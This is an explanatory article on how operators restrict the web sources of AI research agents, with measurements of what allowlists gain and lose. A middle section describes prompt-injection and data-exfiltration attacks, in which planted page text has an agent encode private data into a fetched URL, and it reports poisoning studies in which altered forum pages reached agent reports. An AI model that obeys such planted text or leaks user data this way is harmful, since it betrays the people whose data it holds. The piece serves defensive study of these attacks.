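# Restricting the web sources of AI research systems: what is gained in control, what is lost in coverage, and how to measure both

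## What does it mean to restrict an AI research system's sources?

An AI research system is a program that answers a question by searching the web over many rounds, reading the pages it finds and writing a report with citations. A large language model does the planning, reading and writing. Examples include OpenAI's deep research, which is offered inside ChatGPT, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. According to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), OpenAI describes its product as finding, analysing and synthesising hundreds of online sources into an analyst-level report.

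The people who run an AI research system (a company's IT department, a developer, sometimes the user) can usually limit which sites it may use. The report then depends on what those sites contain. There are several quite different ways to limit sites, and the effect of each depends on the step of the run at which it is applied.

### One research run, step by step

Suppose a user asks whether semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, causes muscle loss. The system first plans its research by splitting the question into narrower ones: what the clinical trials measured, what regulators have warned about, and what patients report. In ChatGPT, the user can edit this plan before the research begins, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*.

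Next the system writes a search query and sends it to a search engine. What comes back is a list of results, and each result has a title, an address and a snippet, a short extract from the page. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) writes the result of search number *t* as

$$R_t = \{(\mathsf{title}_i, \mathsf{url}_i, \mathsf{snippet}_i)\}_{i=1}^k$$

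where *k* is the number of results. Snippets are short but they add up. When a company connects its own search server to Claude Desktop, the desktop application of the AI developer Anthropic, the application keeps up to 10 results per search and cuts each snippet at 600 characters. That is still up to 6,000 characters, or about a thousand words, before the system has opened a single page.

The model then picks the results that look most useful, and a second tool fetches the full text of those pages. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens (word fragments, the units that models read and vendors bill for) and a research paper in PDF at about 125,000. Anthropic's tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, either typed by the user or returned by an earlier search or fetch, so the model chooses what to read largely from the search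 results.

After reading, the model looks for gaps and searches again. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, finding a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and comparative research takes ten or more. Some systems divide this work among several models. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which an orchestrator assigns search tasks, readers extract what they need from each document, and an aggregator condenses the extracts for each task into a mini-report. The orchestrator stops when it judges the material sufficient or when the computing budget runs out. A writer then produces the final text from the mini-reports.

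Later rounds depend on earlier ones. A page read in round one may contain the medical term that round two's query needs, such as "sarcopenia" for loss of muscle. If a restriction blocks that page, the run also loses the searches it would have prompted.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis* reduces the whole procedure to three actions, search, fetch and stop, followed by one function:

$$r = f_{\theta}(q, \mathcal{D})$$

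An AI research system's report *r* depends on the question *q*, the model's trained parameters *θ*, and the pool of evidence *D* collected by its searches and fetches. A fact can enter the report only if it is in *D* or the model retained it from training. Every source restriction changes *D* or what the model may do with *D* when writing the report.

### Where a restriction can act

A filter on search results acts earliest. Pages from excluded sites do not appear in the list, so the model receives neither their titles nor their snippets, and it gets little sign that anything is missing. In Anthropic's search tool, for example, a search with no results returns the same empty list, not an error, whether no such page exists or the filter removed every match.

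A filter on page fetching acts one step later, after the model has read the search snippet. It is easier to notice because the software refuses a request the model has made. Anthropic's fetch tool, for example, returns an error code when the rules do not allow an address.

According to Anthropic's documentation for companies that run Claude Desktop through a third-party provider, such as Amazon's or Google's cloud, an administrator can restrict which pages the model opens without restricting its web searches. The administrator can set a list of allowed network hosts. In ordinary chat and in Cowork, the mode for delegating longer tasks, the application checks every page fetch, including any redirect, against that list before sending the request. The list does not apply to web search, which normally runs on the provider's servers, because it governs only traffic from the application and its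 sandbox, the closed environment in which the model runs commands. The application's optional search server is also exempt. Anthropic tells administrators to add a host if they want the model to open pages there that it found through search.

An administrator who enters three trusted sites has therefore not confined the research to them. Titles and snippets from the rest of the web still reach the model, and 600 characters is enough for a false statistic or instructions aimed at the model. The list controls where the company's machines can send data, but not what evidence reaches the model.

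Other settings have similar gaps. If the company routes page fetches through its own server, that server controls which pages are opened and the list has no effect. In the application's coding sessions, listing a host pre-approves fetches from it but does not block fetches from other hosts, and in the default mode the user gets no prompt before those fetches. In Anthropic's settings for government customers, the list of allowed network hosts also leaves out web search, though it covers web fetch and shell commands in chat and Cowork. Cassidy, which sells AI agents to businesses, has network controls that apply to code execution but not to search or fetching.

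xAI's *Web Search*, the documentation for the Grok models' search tool, describes a single list of allowed domains that applies to both searching and browsing. Anthropic's *Tools* explains that search and fetch are configured separately in its service for hosted agents, and each accepts its own list of domains.

The same list can behave differently in the search and fetch tools. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, an entry for the search tool may name one section of a site, such as its blog. The fetch tool compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches any page. If a developer copies a blog-only allowlist into both tools, the system can find the blog posts but cannot open them. An older edition of Anthropic's fetch documentation listed paths as supported, so this is worth rechecking occasionally.

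The last place a rule can apply is citation, where the system searches and reads freely but the writer may cite only approved sites. This rule changes the reference list but not *D*, so an unapproved page can still shape the argument without being cited. Even without such a rule, citations are an incomplete record of what the system read. OpenAI's API returns a separate list of every URL the model consulted, and OpenAI's *Web search* notes that this list is often longer than the list of citations. Checking whether a restriction held requires the list of consulted URLs.

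### Allowlists, blocklists and preferred lists

An allowlist limits the system to the sites on the list. A blocklist excludes the sites on it and permits the rest. A preferred list gives some sites more weight but leaves the whole web available.

ChatGPT's deep research lets the user enter a list of sites and use it as either an allowlist or a preferred list. If the option "Prioritize these sites, but allow full-web search" is off, the system searches only the listed sites. Turning it on gives those sites more weight and lets the system search the rest of the web as well. OpenAI added the option to search specific sites in a February 2026 update, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*.

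A setting's name can be misleading about whether it restricts sources or only favors some of them. Google Cloud's *Google Search tool* has a setting called "Preferred domains", but Google describes it as a list of domains "to restrict search results to", which makes it an allowlist.

Developers who build their own research systems meet these lists as parameters, and the limits vary a good deal. Two of the suppliers need a word of introduction. Parallel sells web search to developers of AI agents and calls its lists a source policy. Harvey makes AI software for lawyers and, in the feature that Harvey's *Shaped Web Search* describes, passes its searches through Parallel. These are the limits in the documentation of late 2026:

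| Product | Most permitted sites | Most excluded sites | Both lists at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (programming interface) | 100 | 100 | Unclear |
| Anthropic (programming interface) | No number given | No number given | No |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | No |
| Google Cloud | 20 | 2,000 | Yes; exclusion wins |
| Parallel | 200 entries across both lists | 200 entries across both lists | Yes; exclusion wins |
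| Harvey | 10 | 10 | No |

The OpenAI entry is unclear because the documentation's text describes up to 100 allowed "or" up to 100 blocked domains, but the sample code below it sets both lists. The sample, a search about semaglutide, allows five sites (PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies) and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. The blocklist has no effect in this sample because none of the blocked sites is part of an allowed one.

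Having both lists is useful when one site mixes good and bad sections. Parallel lets a developer allow a site but exclude its archive. It also accepts a whole domain ending such as .gov, so one entry admits thousands of sites. With xAI's five entries, a developer can name at most five sites. That may be enough for a question about one company's products, but for a medical or legal question it will leave out most of the places where evidence could be.

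### A rule in software and a request in a prompt

Software enforces all the lists in the table, with the possible exception of Harvey's. A program, rather than the model, compares the address of each page with the list and drops pages the list doesn't permit. The other way to steer the choice of sources is to state the preference in the prompt, the instructions that the model reads before it starts. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, includes a system prompt with instructions to prefer authoritative sources, such as peer-reviewed papers, and to cite only from the snippets that the agent's searches returned.

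A model will often follow such a request, but the request is only one of many pieces of text that influence its output, including the pages it retrieves. The model can misclassify sources as authoritative or stop following the instruction during a long run. An instruction in a prompt is therefore not enough for an operator to assure an auditor that no page from a given site entered the run.

The software rule has the opposite weakness. It filters by address alone, so it cannot apply an instruction such as "use forums for patients' experiences but not for dosage", which a model can at least attempt to follow. This is presumably why Parallel advises developers who merely prefer certain sources to state that preference in plain words in the search objective, and to use the hard filter only when they really need it. A later section covers how well preferences and other softer controls work.

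Harvey's feature is between the two. A lawyer types "Search using only the following sources" and a list of up to ten addresses into the prompt. The feature works only for organisations that have accepted Parallel as a subprocessor, which suggests that Harvey turns the sentence into a Parallel source policy. Harvey does not explain the conversion, so a firm that relies on the list for compliance would want to ask how it works.

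### Why operators restrict

Anthropic gives security as the reason for such restrictions, and it is as concerned about data leaving as about bad content coming in. A research system may hold private documents while it reads untrusted pages, and those pages can contain text that tries to give it instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, described a common pattern in September 2025. The attacker plants instructions for the model to collect private data, encode it into a web address on the attacker's server, and fetch that address. The attacker then reads the data in the server's log. Anthropic blocks this version of the attack by not letting the fetch tool open addresses that the model has constructed. Willison called an allowlist of domains a "much stronger mechanism", though some attacks still get past one, as the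 next section explains.

Harvey gives source quality as its reason for restricting sources. It recommends allowlists for specialised topics and blocklists to remove noise such as general reference sites, and it suggests that a firm's teams agree on common domains so that their research is consistent. Another reason is compliance. Parallel's documentation accepts hard filters for "compliance-bound corpora", meaning work that may draw only on an approved set of documents.

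Restricting sources may save money by leaving the system less to read. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches and bills the results as input tokens, and by its estimates one long PDF costs as much to read as fifty average web pages. But vendors also offer more direct controls, such as caps on the number of searches or on the tokens taken from each page. Cost is a weaker reason to restrict sources when these controls can save money without ruling out any site in advance.

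### Precision, recall and the tradeoff

Precision and recall, two measures from the study of search engines, can show what a restriction gains and loses. Here they are applied to findings. A finding is one separate piece of evidence that a good report should contain, whichever page it appears on. Precision is the share of the run's output that is relevant. Recall is the share of all existing relevant findings that the output includes.

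Say that 20 relevant findings exist on semaglutide and muscle loss. The run reports 8 of them, together with 2 irrelevant ones. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{8}{8+2} = 80\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{8}{20} = 40\%$$

Now suppose the operator adds an allowlist of official health sites and runs the question again. The new report contains 6 relevant findings and nothing irrelevant, so precision has risen to 100%, but recall has fallen to 30%. These numbers are invented, but an operator should expect a list of good sites that is too short to cause both changes.

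The basic tradeoff is that removing a site removes its risks and its evidence together, because a list works on whole sites or, at best, sections of them. Anyone can plant a false claim about a drug on Reddit, for example, but patients also describe side effects there in their own words. OpenAI's sample list of five entries also omits more formal sources. It includes PubMed, which mostly carries abstracts, but not its sister archive PubMed Central, which has the free full texts at a separate address. It also omits the European Medicines Agency. These sources are missing because the list is short, not because anyone would consider them dangerous or unreliable.

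Parallel, which sells this kind of filter, warns customers that source policies "can significantly reduce result quality by excluding relevant pages from retrieval" and recommends them only when absolutely necessary. It does not give a figure for the reduction.

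## What does an allowlist protect against, and what still gets through?

Operators who restrict sources usually worry about several risks, and an allowlist works much better against some than others. Suppose the research system answering the earlier semaglutide question can also read the user's medical records.

Four things could go wrong. A retrieved page could carry a prompt injection, such as an order to recommend a particular clinic. A page could also contain a falsehood but no instructions, which is called content poisoning. An example is a forum post claiming that an invented supplement prevents muscle loss. The system could leak private data from the medical records by including it in a web address it requests. Or it could cite a page that is merely bad, such as a garbled summary of a trial on a site that exists to sell advertising.

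An allowlist blocks most low-quality pages and all pages on attacker-owned sites, provided none of those sites is on the list. It also makes it harder to send data out of the system, though some gaps remain. It does little to stop text that an outsider plants on a site the operator trusts, whether or not the text contains instructions.

### The case for a fixed rule

A language model receives its instructions and the retrieved pages as one body of text, and no current model reliably keeps the two apart. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, concludes that ordinary code, rather than the model, should make all security decisions. His example is an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce, a sales program. The operator limits the agent's network access to the customer database and Salesforce. A planted instruction may still mislead the model, but the model cannot reach the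 attacker's server.

An allowlist's main advantage over the alternatives is that nobody has to recognise an attack. Some operators use a second model to screen pages, but that model reads the same hostile text and can fail in the same way. Others ask the user to approve risky actions, but according to Vardanyan, users who get too many requests approve them out of habit. Screening is also hard because, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks now resemble a con artist's email more than a crude command. Detecting one is therefore as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

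Vardanyan, who founded a company that makes browser agents, bases his argument on about a year of operating one. He considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable for an agent with access to someone's bank and email. That standard makes sense when a single mistake can move money. It is harder to apply to a system that only writes reports, because a strict allowlist excludes evidence the system could use, which isn't a problem for an agent that copies records between two programs.

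For research agents, Vardanyan suggests an allowlist containing, for example, LinkedIn and public news sites. But LinkedIn's members write most of its content, so the list limits which sites the agent reads without controlling who wrote the text it finds there.

### Private data in a requested address

In the attack Willison described, private data reaches the attacker's server log as part of a requested address. The user may not notice, because software also requests addresses in the background, for example to load an image.

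Restricting page fetches to trusted sites helps a great deal here, because the attacker's server is not on the list. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) says such a list helps but is "not a complete solution". Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link can start at a trusted address and end at the attacker's. Strict rules also trigger frequent warnings about harmless pages, and people who see many false alarms learn to click through them without thinking.

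The redirect problem is a flaw in how some software applies a list, and checking every step of the redirect, as Claude Desktop does, mostly fixes it. The argument about false alarms applies only if users can override the warning. If an administrator's list allows no override, users can't learn to ignore the warning, and the drawback is that pages are missing from the report. OpenAI was designing for the general public, who visit far more sites than any list could include, and it chose to check each exact address against an independent index of public pages.

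Search queries can also leak private information, and an allowlist may not prevent this, because a filter on results acts only after the query has reached the search provider. *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes a test called MosaicLeaks with 1,001 research tasks that combine private company documents with the public web. An observer who saw only the search queries could infer what the company was researching and the answers to some private questions. Agents that did better at the tasks tended to put more private context into their queries, and so leaked more.

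An allowlist of websites also doesn't screen text that arrives by other routes. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside security researchers, in which the hostile text was in an email. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's messages. Limiting what a system reads makes hostile text less likely to reach the model, and limiting what the system can do reduces the damage when some gets through.

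### Who wrote the page?

An operator who puts a site on an allowlist is trusting the people who write there, but the software checks only the address. According to Luo and colleagues, the basic weakness of filtering by source is that it uses the publisher's identity to judge whether content is credible, so an attacker's edits to a trusted publisher's page are trusted too.

Reddit and Wikipedia are obvious examples of sites where outsiders write the content, but others are easier to miss. A US government library hosts ClinicalTrials.gov, one of the five sites in OpenAI's sample allowlist, but the companies and universities that run the trials write the entries. That does not make the registry unreliable, but readers can tell little from the .gov ending about who wrote a given entry. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) recounts the case of a software developer who used code that ChatGPT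 had taken from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500. Most allowlists for programming questions would include GitHub, because much of the world's public code is there.

An established site can be a better place for an attacker than a new one because its pages already rank well in search. Filters that exclude recently created domains don't catch edits to old pages. If the search tool accepts entries for parts of a site, an operator can reduce this risk by listing only the sections that the site's own staff write.

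### How often an altered page reaches the report

Security researchers at Cornell Tech measured this route in a May 2026 paper, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. It uses 176 questions in 11 topic clusters, including antivirus software, dating apps, cryptocurrency and how to cancel a Comcast subscription. The researchers ran them through three open research systems (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) and the commercial products of OpenAI and Google. They counted pages from eight platforms as user-generated: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora.

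These platforms supplied 17 to 23% of the URLs that the open systems retrieved. For the commercial products, the researchers could see only citations. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations (623 of 5,157) and 0.4% of OpenAI's (3 of 748). OpenAI's system may read such pages without citing them, but an outsider cannot tell. The researchers picked topics where people often turn to forums and where manipulation could be profitable, so the shares would probably be lower for questions about tax law, for example.

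The open systems repeatedly retrieved the same pages when questions were reworded, so a single altered page can affect many reports. For each system, at least 10 of the 11 clusters contained a user-generated page that the system retrieved for two or more questions. One YouTube video comparing products came up for 11 questions.

To see how much, the researchers simulated altered pages inside their own test software and left the live web alone. Each altered page promoted something fictional, such as a restaurant that does not exist. They then recorded three events for each run. *E* is exposure, meaning that the system received the altered text. *C* is a citation, meaning that the final report cited the altered page. *M* is a mention, meaning that the final report named the fictional item. No report ever named it without exposure, so

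$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[M \mid E]$$

The last term is success given exposure: the share of exposed runs in which the planted claim reached the report. With one altered page per system and topic, and with the system reading search snippets, the results were:

| System | Exposure | Success given exposure | Share of all reports affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
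| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

With Co-STORM, about 61 out of 100 runs received the altered text. Roughly half of those, 31, produced a report that named the fictional item (0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307).

The paper's headline range of 57 to 76% is the exposure column. The abstract also says that 38 to 51% of reports cite the planted text, and Luo and colleagues repeat that range in their survey. In the detailed results, however, this range is the middle column, which gives the rate of mentions among exposed runs only. Of all reports, 22 to 37% named the fictional item.

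A later test by the same researchers shows why it helps to separate exposure from success given exposure. Moderators of a forum on medical supplements had acknowledged that people were already attempting this kind of manipulation, so the researchers tried Co-STORM on 460 questions drawn from such communities. Exposure fell to 21.5% because the questions were more varied, while success given exposure was 46.5%, about the same as before. The product of the two was 10%, a third of the earlier figure, almost entirely because exposure fell.

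Exposure is the factor an allowlist changes. If the list leaves out every site that could host the altered page, exposure to that page is zero, and so is the product. If Reddit stays on the list because patients' accounts are useful, the list gives no protection against an altered Reddit thread. The Cornell Tech researchers also tested blocking all eight platforms, which loses some evidence, as a later section discusses. They note that this doesn't block other publicly writable sites or ordinary sites that someone has broken into.

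All three open systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write their reports. A stronger model might repeat planted claims less often. It would probably have less effect on exposure, because that depends heavily on what the search engine returns.

### How common are planted instructions?

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million URLs.

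Site operators had placed 80.6% of these instructions, often to disrupt or detect the programs that copy their content. A typical one tells an AI system to ignore its task and return random numbers. When the researchers added results from two other internet scans, only 13 of the 15,387 instructions in total were meant to extract secrets or hidden prompts.

An allowlist works well against these injections. When a site's operator wrote the instruction, excluding the site keeps it out. Injections were also rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains than on lower-ranked ones, so a list of prominent sites avoids many of them.

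Ordinary users had placed 1.8% of the injected instructions in Common Crawl, through comments and forum posts. But an allowlist works by site, and user-written injections appeared on 81 of the 285 affected hosts (28%), where the site's name is a poor guide to who wrote the text.

The risk to a given run also depends on whether the model follows injected instructions. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages containing real injections and asked for a summary. Closed commercial models followed the injected instruction in 0.6% of runs. Small open models followed it in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that the instruction was hidden from human readers. In six runs, the model flagged the instruction but still followed it. The experiment tested only summaries of single pages, whereas a research system uses tools and searches repeatedly.

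The figure of eight per million is a lower bound, because the researchers searched only for known, mostly English phrases, and Common Crawl misses many pages behind a login. Common Crawl would also miss instructions that a site shows only to AI agents. Searching for such phrases cannot count content poisoning, which contains no instructions.

Malicious prompt injections on the web may be increasing. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google found 32% more of them in February 2026 than in November 2025, though neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint saw sophisticated coordinated campaigns. Google left social media for a separate study, so its scan omits many places where outsiders can post. Some newer cases are plainly criminal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that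 the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. An allowlist would keep a research system away from such sites unless the operator had approved one by mistake.

### What happens after the system reads a bad page

Dong and colleagues built SafeSearch, a test with 300 harmless questions. For each question, they added one unreliable page to the real search results and checked whether the answer showed a particular harm. The cases are split equally among prompt injection, misinformation, harmful output, bias and advertising. Because the unreliable page is always among the results, the success rate corresponds to success given exposure in the Cornell Tech formula and does not estimate how often systems fail in ordinary use.

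The researchers tested each of 17 models in up to three set-ups: a single search with the user's own words, a model that can search up to three times, and a small deep research system. GPT-4.1-mini with a single search failed in 90.5% of trials, while the safest combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with up to three searches, failed in 4.6%. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Average failure rates hide a difference between prompt injection and misinformation that matters for source lists. When GPT-4.1-mini moved from a single search to the deep research set-up, its failure rate fell from 88.9% to 9.4% on prompt injection, but only from 96.7% to 77.2% on misinformation. Further reading gives a model more chances to discount a stray instruction, but it may find nothing that contradicts a false claim that is hard to verify. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in 3,520 simulated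 research runs. A manipulation without any instructions made the attacker's choice the top recommendation in 16 to 28% of reports, while prompt injection had almost no effect.

The benefit seems to come more from the amount of searching than from the design of the system. When Dong and colleagues forced GPT-4.1-mini to run nine searches in the simpler tool-calling set-up, its overall failure rate fell to 36.7%, compared with 46.2% in the deep research set-up with the same number of searches. Giving models fewer search results raised the failure rate, because the bad page then made up more of what they read.

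This suggests that a short allowlist could make an attack more likely to succeed once the system reads an altered page on a permitted site, because the list may exclude pages that would have contradicted it. An operator who counts only the hostile sites removed would miss this effect. Its size is unknown, since neither SafeSearch nor the Cornell Tech study tested an allowlist in this way.

Readers are unlikely to catch the problem from the quality of the writing. In the set-up with up to three searches, an automated rater scored how useful the answers seemed, averaging 91.4 out of 100 without the bad page and 92.2 with it.

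### Low quality without an attacker

Bad pages also turn up when nobody has planted anything. Dong and colleagues collected 8,933 top-ranked results for the kinds of questions that users ask, and 4.3% came from content farms or similar sites with shallow text and heavy advertising. That sounds small, but a research run reads many pages. If each of 30 pages independently had a 4.3% chance of being one of these, the chance of meeting at least one would be

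$$1 - (1 - 0.043)^{30} \approx 73\%$$

Real results are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

The same researchers asked a small model 1,000 health questions with and without web search. Turning search on changed the yes-or-no answer in 46 cases. Reading these cases, they found that the model had often become more accepting of risky or unverified treatments after retrieving anecdotes or poor sources.

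An allowlist works best against content farms. It removes almost all of them, including those nobody has identified yet, which a blocklist cannot do. It still lets through errors on reputable sites, though a site's reputation is a fair guide to the quality of its average page. Reputation is less useful against an attacker, who can choose which page to alter.

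## Why can a report built on a short source list look complete when it is not?

A report built on a short source list can look complete because readers can check the evidence it includes but cannot see what the allowlist excluded. People misjudged the completeness of their searches long before AI research systems existed. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how much two lawyers missed when they searched the documents of a real lawsuit.

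### What the lawyers missed

The collection held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for the defence in a large corporate case. STAIRS, an IBM program, searched their full text for the words a user entered. The two principal defence lawyers made 51 requests for information, which two paralegals turned into queries. Each search continued until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, the minimum the lawyers considered essential for the defence.

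To estimate what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron then took random samples from unretrieved parts of the collection where relevant documents seemed likely. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that their searches had not retrieved them. Across the 40 requests included in the results (the other 11 were used to check the method), the searches had found 20% of the relevant documents on average, with a range of 2.8% to 78.7%. The true figures may be lower, because the samples covered only part of the collection.

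Average precision was 79%. A lawyer who read ten retrieved documents would find about eight of them useful, but couldn't tell from reading them that the search had missed four out of five relevant documents.

Blair and Maron thought the lawyers overestimated recall more because of the limits of memory than because precision was high. The lawyers recognised important documents with almost perfect consistency when they saw them, but nobody could list from memory everything that mattered in 350,000 pages. Blair and Maron also tested whether the lawyers had mistaken high precision for high recall. Where a lawyer accepted the first set of results, precision averaged 85.4%, somewhat above the overall mean, but the difference was not statistically significant.

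The lawyers missed documents because their search terms didn't match the documents' wording. One request concerned an accident, and many relevant documents called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty". Modern search engines handle synonyms much better, and a source list removes evidence in a different way, so the 20% figure can't be used to estimate how much an allowlist removes from an AI system's research (the next section covers measurements of that). The lawyers' misjudgement of how much they had found is more relevant to allowlists, where it may be harder to correct. A STAIRS user with enough time could find the missing documents by trying other search terms, but a system restricted to an allowlist can't reach pages on excluded sites whatever terms it uses.

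### An empty result looks the same either way

Suppose a search restricted to five sites finds nothing about semaglutide and eyesight. An accurate report would say that these queries found nothing on these five sites. The model can easily shorten this to "there is no evidence that semaglutide affects eyesight", which is a claim about all medical evidence. An empty result looks the same whether or not the filter caused it, so there is little in the result to prompt the model to mention the restriction.

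*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a paper on using AI to check whether other AI agents have met the requirements of a task, limits any claim that something is absent to the material the checking system examined. To establish that an agent never used a particular tool, the system goes through every recorded tool call. A quick search with no matches is not enough, and neither is a shortened view of the record. An operator could apply the same rule to research reports by requiring them to list the permitted sites and the queries beside every "no evidence" statement. Readers could then see what the statement covers, though this would not recover any missed evidence.

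A permitted page can seem to open without delivering the evidence. A web server answers each request with a status code, and code 200 means success. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) reports a test in October 2026 that fetched thousands of pages with a simple program. Of the pages returned with code 200, 20.9% lacked their main content. The program had instead received, for example, a test for robots, an error message, or an empty frame that a browser would fill by running scripts. A closer review of a sample suggested that the automatic labels behind this figure overcount such pages, by about five percentage points in the part of the data reviewed.

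Commercial systems have similar blind spots. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put test pages with hidden codes on their own servers and asked AI search services to report the codes. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's services all missed text that appears only after a browser runs JavaScript. On pages of a megabyte or more, xAI's service reported only codes from the first half megabyte, without telling the user it had stopped there. An operator who checks the log would see a successful visit to an approved site.

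### Which evidence goes missing

A source list chosen for reputation doesn't remove evidence at random, so it can bias a report as well as make it thinner. Random removal would also leave less evidence, but it wouldn't bias the report on average.

In the lawsuit Blair and Maron studied, a search could miss more documents from one side than the other, though because of wording rather than a restricted source list. People who criticised the accident tended to call it an "accident", while those personally involved, and perhaps to blame, preferred phrases like "unfortunate situation". A search for "accident" was therefore more likely to find the critics' documents than those of the people who knew most about what had happened.

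The published rules for one allowlist help show how a reputation list produces its own slant. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of 1,397 Japanese domains for checking claims made by language models. They admitted a site only if some outside institution had already vetted it. Government bodies, universities and companies qualified through restricted Japanese domain endings, news organisations through the national newspaper association, and more companies through stock exchange listings. They also admitted sites that Japanese Wikipedia had cited at least twice on pages about politics, incidents, disasters and elections.

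These rules are sensible, but they all favour sources that an institution has already recognised. A new research group without a university address would usually fail, as would a residents' association that tests its own water. A foreign regulator is included only if Wikipedia's editors happen to have cited it often enough. The researchers also excluded blogging platforms because it is often unclear who is responsible for a post. That is a fair reason, but a dissenting specialist may publish first on a blog. An operator won't find out what a list lacks without a pilot like the one the researchers ran. They had started with a narrower list and added two of the four groups after the people checking claims in the pilot kept needing sources that the list did not contain.

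Language is another source of slant. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) note in *Is Misinformation More Open?* that Media Bias/Fact Check, whose ratings researchers often use to identify reliable news sites, focuses on English-language sources. An allowlist built from its top-rated sites may omit a respected Portuguese newspaper simply because nobody rated it. Four of the five sites in OpenAI's sample for semaglutide belong to the US government, and the fifth belongs to the World Health Organization (WHO).

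A short source list also tends to miss recent work, because it takes time for a site to earn a reputation or a study to get through a journal. PubMed mostly indexes articles that a journal has accepted, so a finding may be public for months before a system limited to the sample list can find it. Official agencies usually publish a position after their experts have settled their disagreements, and much of the disagreement is left out of what they publish.

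We can know that sources are not missing at random without knowing which way their absence biases the conclusion. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an automated judge that could check only the citations it managed to retrieve. Publishers' access policies differ between fields, so the judge could check more citations in some fields than in others. The paper describes the missing cases as plausibly non-random but does not identify the direction of the bias. In medicine the direction is easier to predict, because researchers know that trials with disappointing results are less likely to reach a journal (discussed in a later section).

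### Broken chains

Some evidence turns up only because an earlier document contained a clue to it. Blair and Maron followed one such trail through the lawsuit's files, starting with "trap correction", a key phrase from one of the requests. They found that other documents called the same thing the "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system". The search led them to the inventor, who used yet another name in his own documents, and then to tests in another city, where people wrote about the "air truck". They stopped after more than 40 hours because they had run out of time.

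An allowlist can cut a trail like this at any step. Suppose a finding depends on four documents, each of which leads to the next, and the list leaves each one reachable with a probability of 0.8. If the four are independent, the chance of reaching the end is

$$0.8^4 = 0.4096 \approx 41\%$$

A list that keeps 80% of the documents therefore keeps only 41% of such findings. Blair and Maron used similar arithmetic to explain the lawyers' results. A query with five required terms works only if the searcher thinks of all five and the document contains them. If each of these ten conditions holds with probability 0.7, the query finds less than 3% of the relevant documents.

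Independence is a strong assumption for source lists. If all four documents are on the same site, the list includes either all of them or none, and the chain survives with probability 0.8. At the other extreme, if no two of them are ever missing at the same time, the probability is 0.2. More than one chain may also lead to the same finding. With two separate four-step chains, and all documents independent, the probability that at least one chain survives is about 0.65.

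A system can also miss evidence on a permitted site because the page that would have led it there is excluded. If it would have learned a technical term such as "sarcopenia" only from an excluded page, it may never search for that term, and so miss a PubMed abstract that an audit of the source list would count as available.

### One origin on several sites

A restricted report may cite four approved sites for the same claim, and readers will tend to take this as strong confirmation. With the semaglutide list, all four citations could go back to one trial. The company that ran the trial enters the results on ClinicalTrials.gov and publishes an article, whose abstract appears on PubMed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the trial when deciding whether to approve the drug, and a WHO document may then summarise the article. The FDA's review adds independent scrutiny, but all four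 sources rely on the same patients and measurements.

Counting citations to sources that copy one another as independent makes a claim look far more certain than it is. If two independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong only 1% of the time, but if the second copies the first, both are wrong 10% of the time.

Sources also repeat one another on the open web, probably more often, because news sites constantly copy each other. But an allowlist may also exclude the one independent study that disagrees. Each trial has a registration number, so the system can group sources by that number before counting them, and four citations of the same trial will count as one.

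### Permitted sites that the system cannot read

The system often cannot use every source on the operator's list. Some publishers charge for access, so the system gets only an abstract or an opening paragraph, and many try to block AI companies' programs.

Website owners have two main ways to restrict access by automated programs. They can publish a file called robots.txt to ask named programs to stay away, but each program's owner decides whether to comply. They can also set the site's server to refuse requests from those programs, which is called active blocking.

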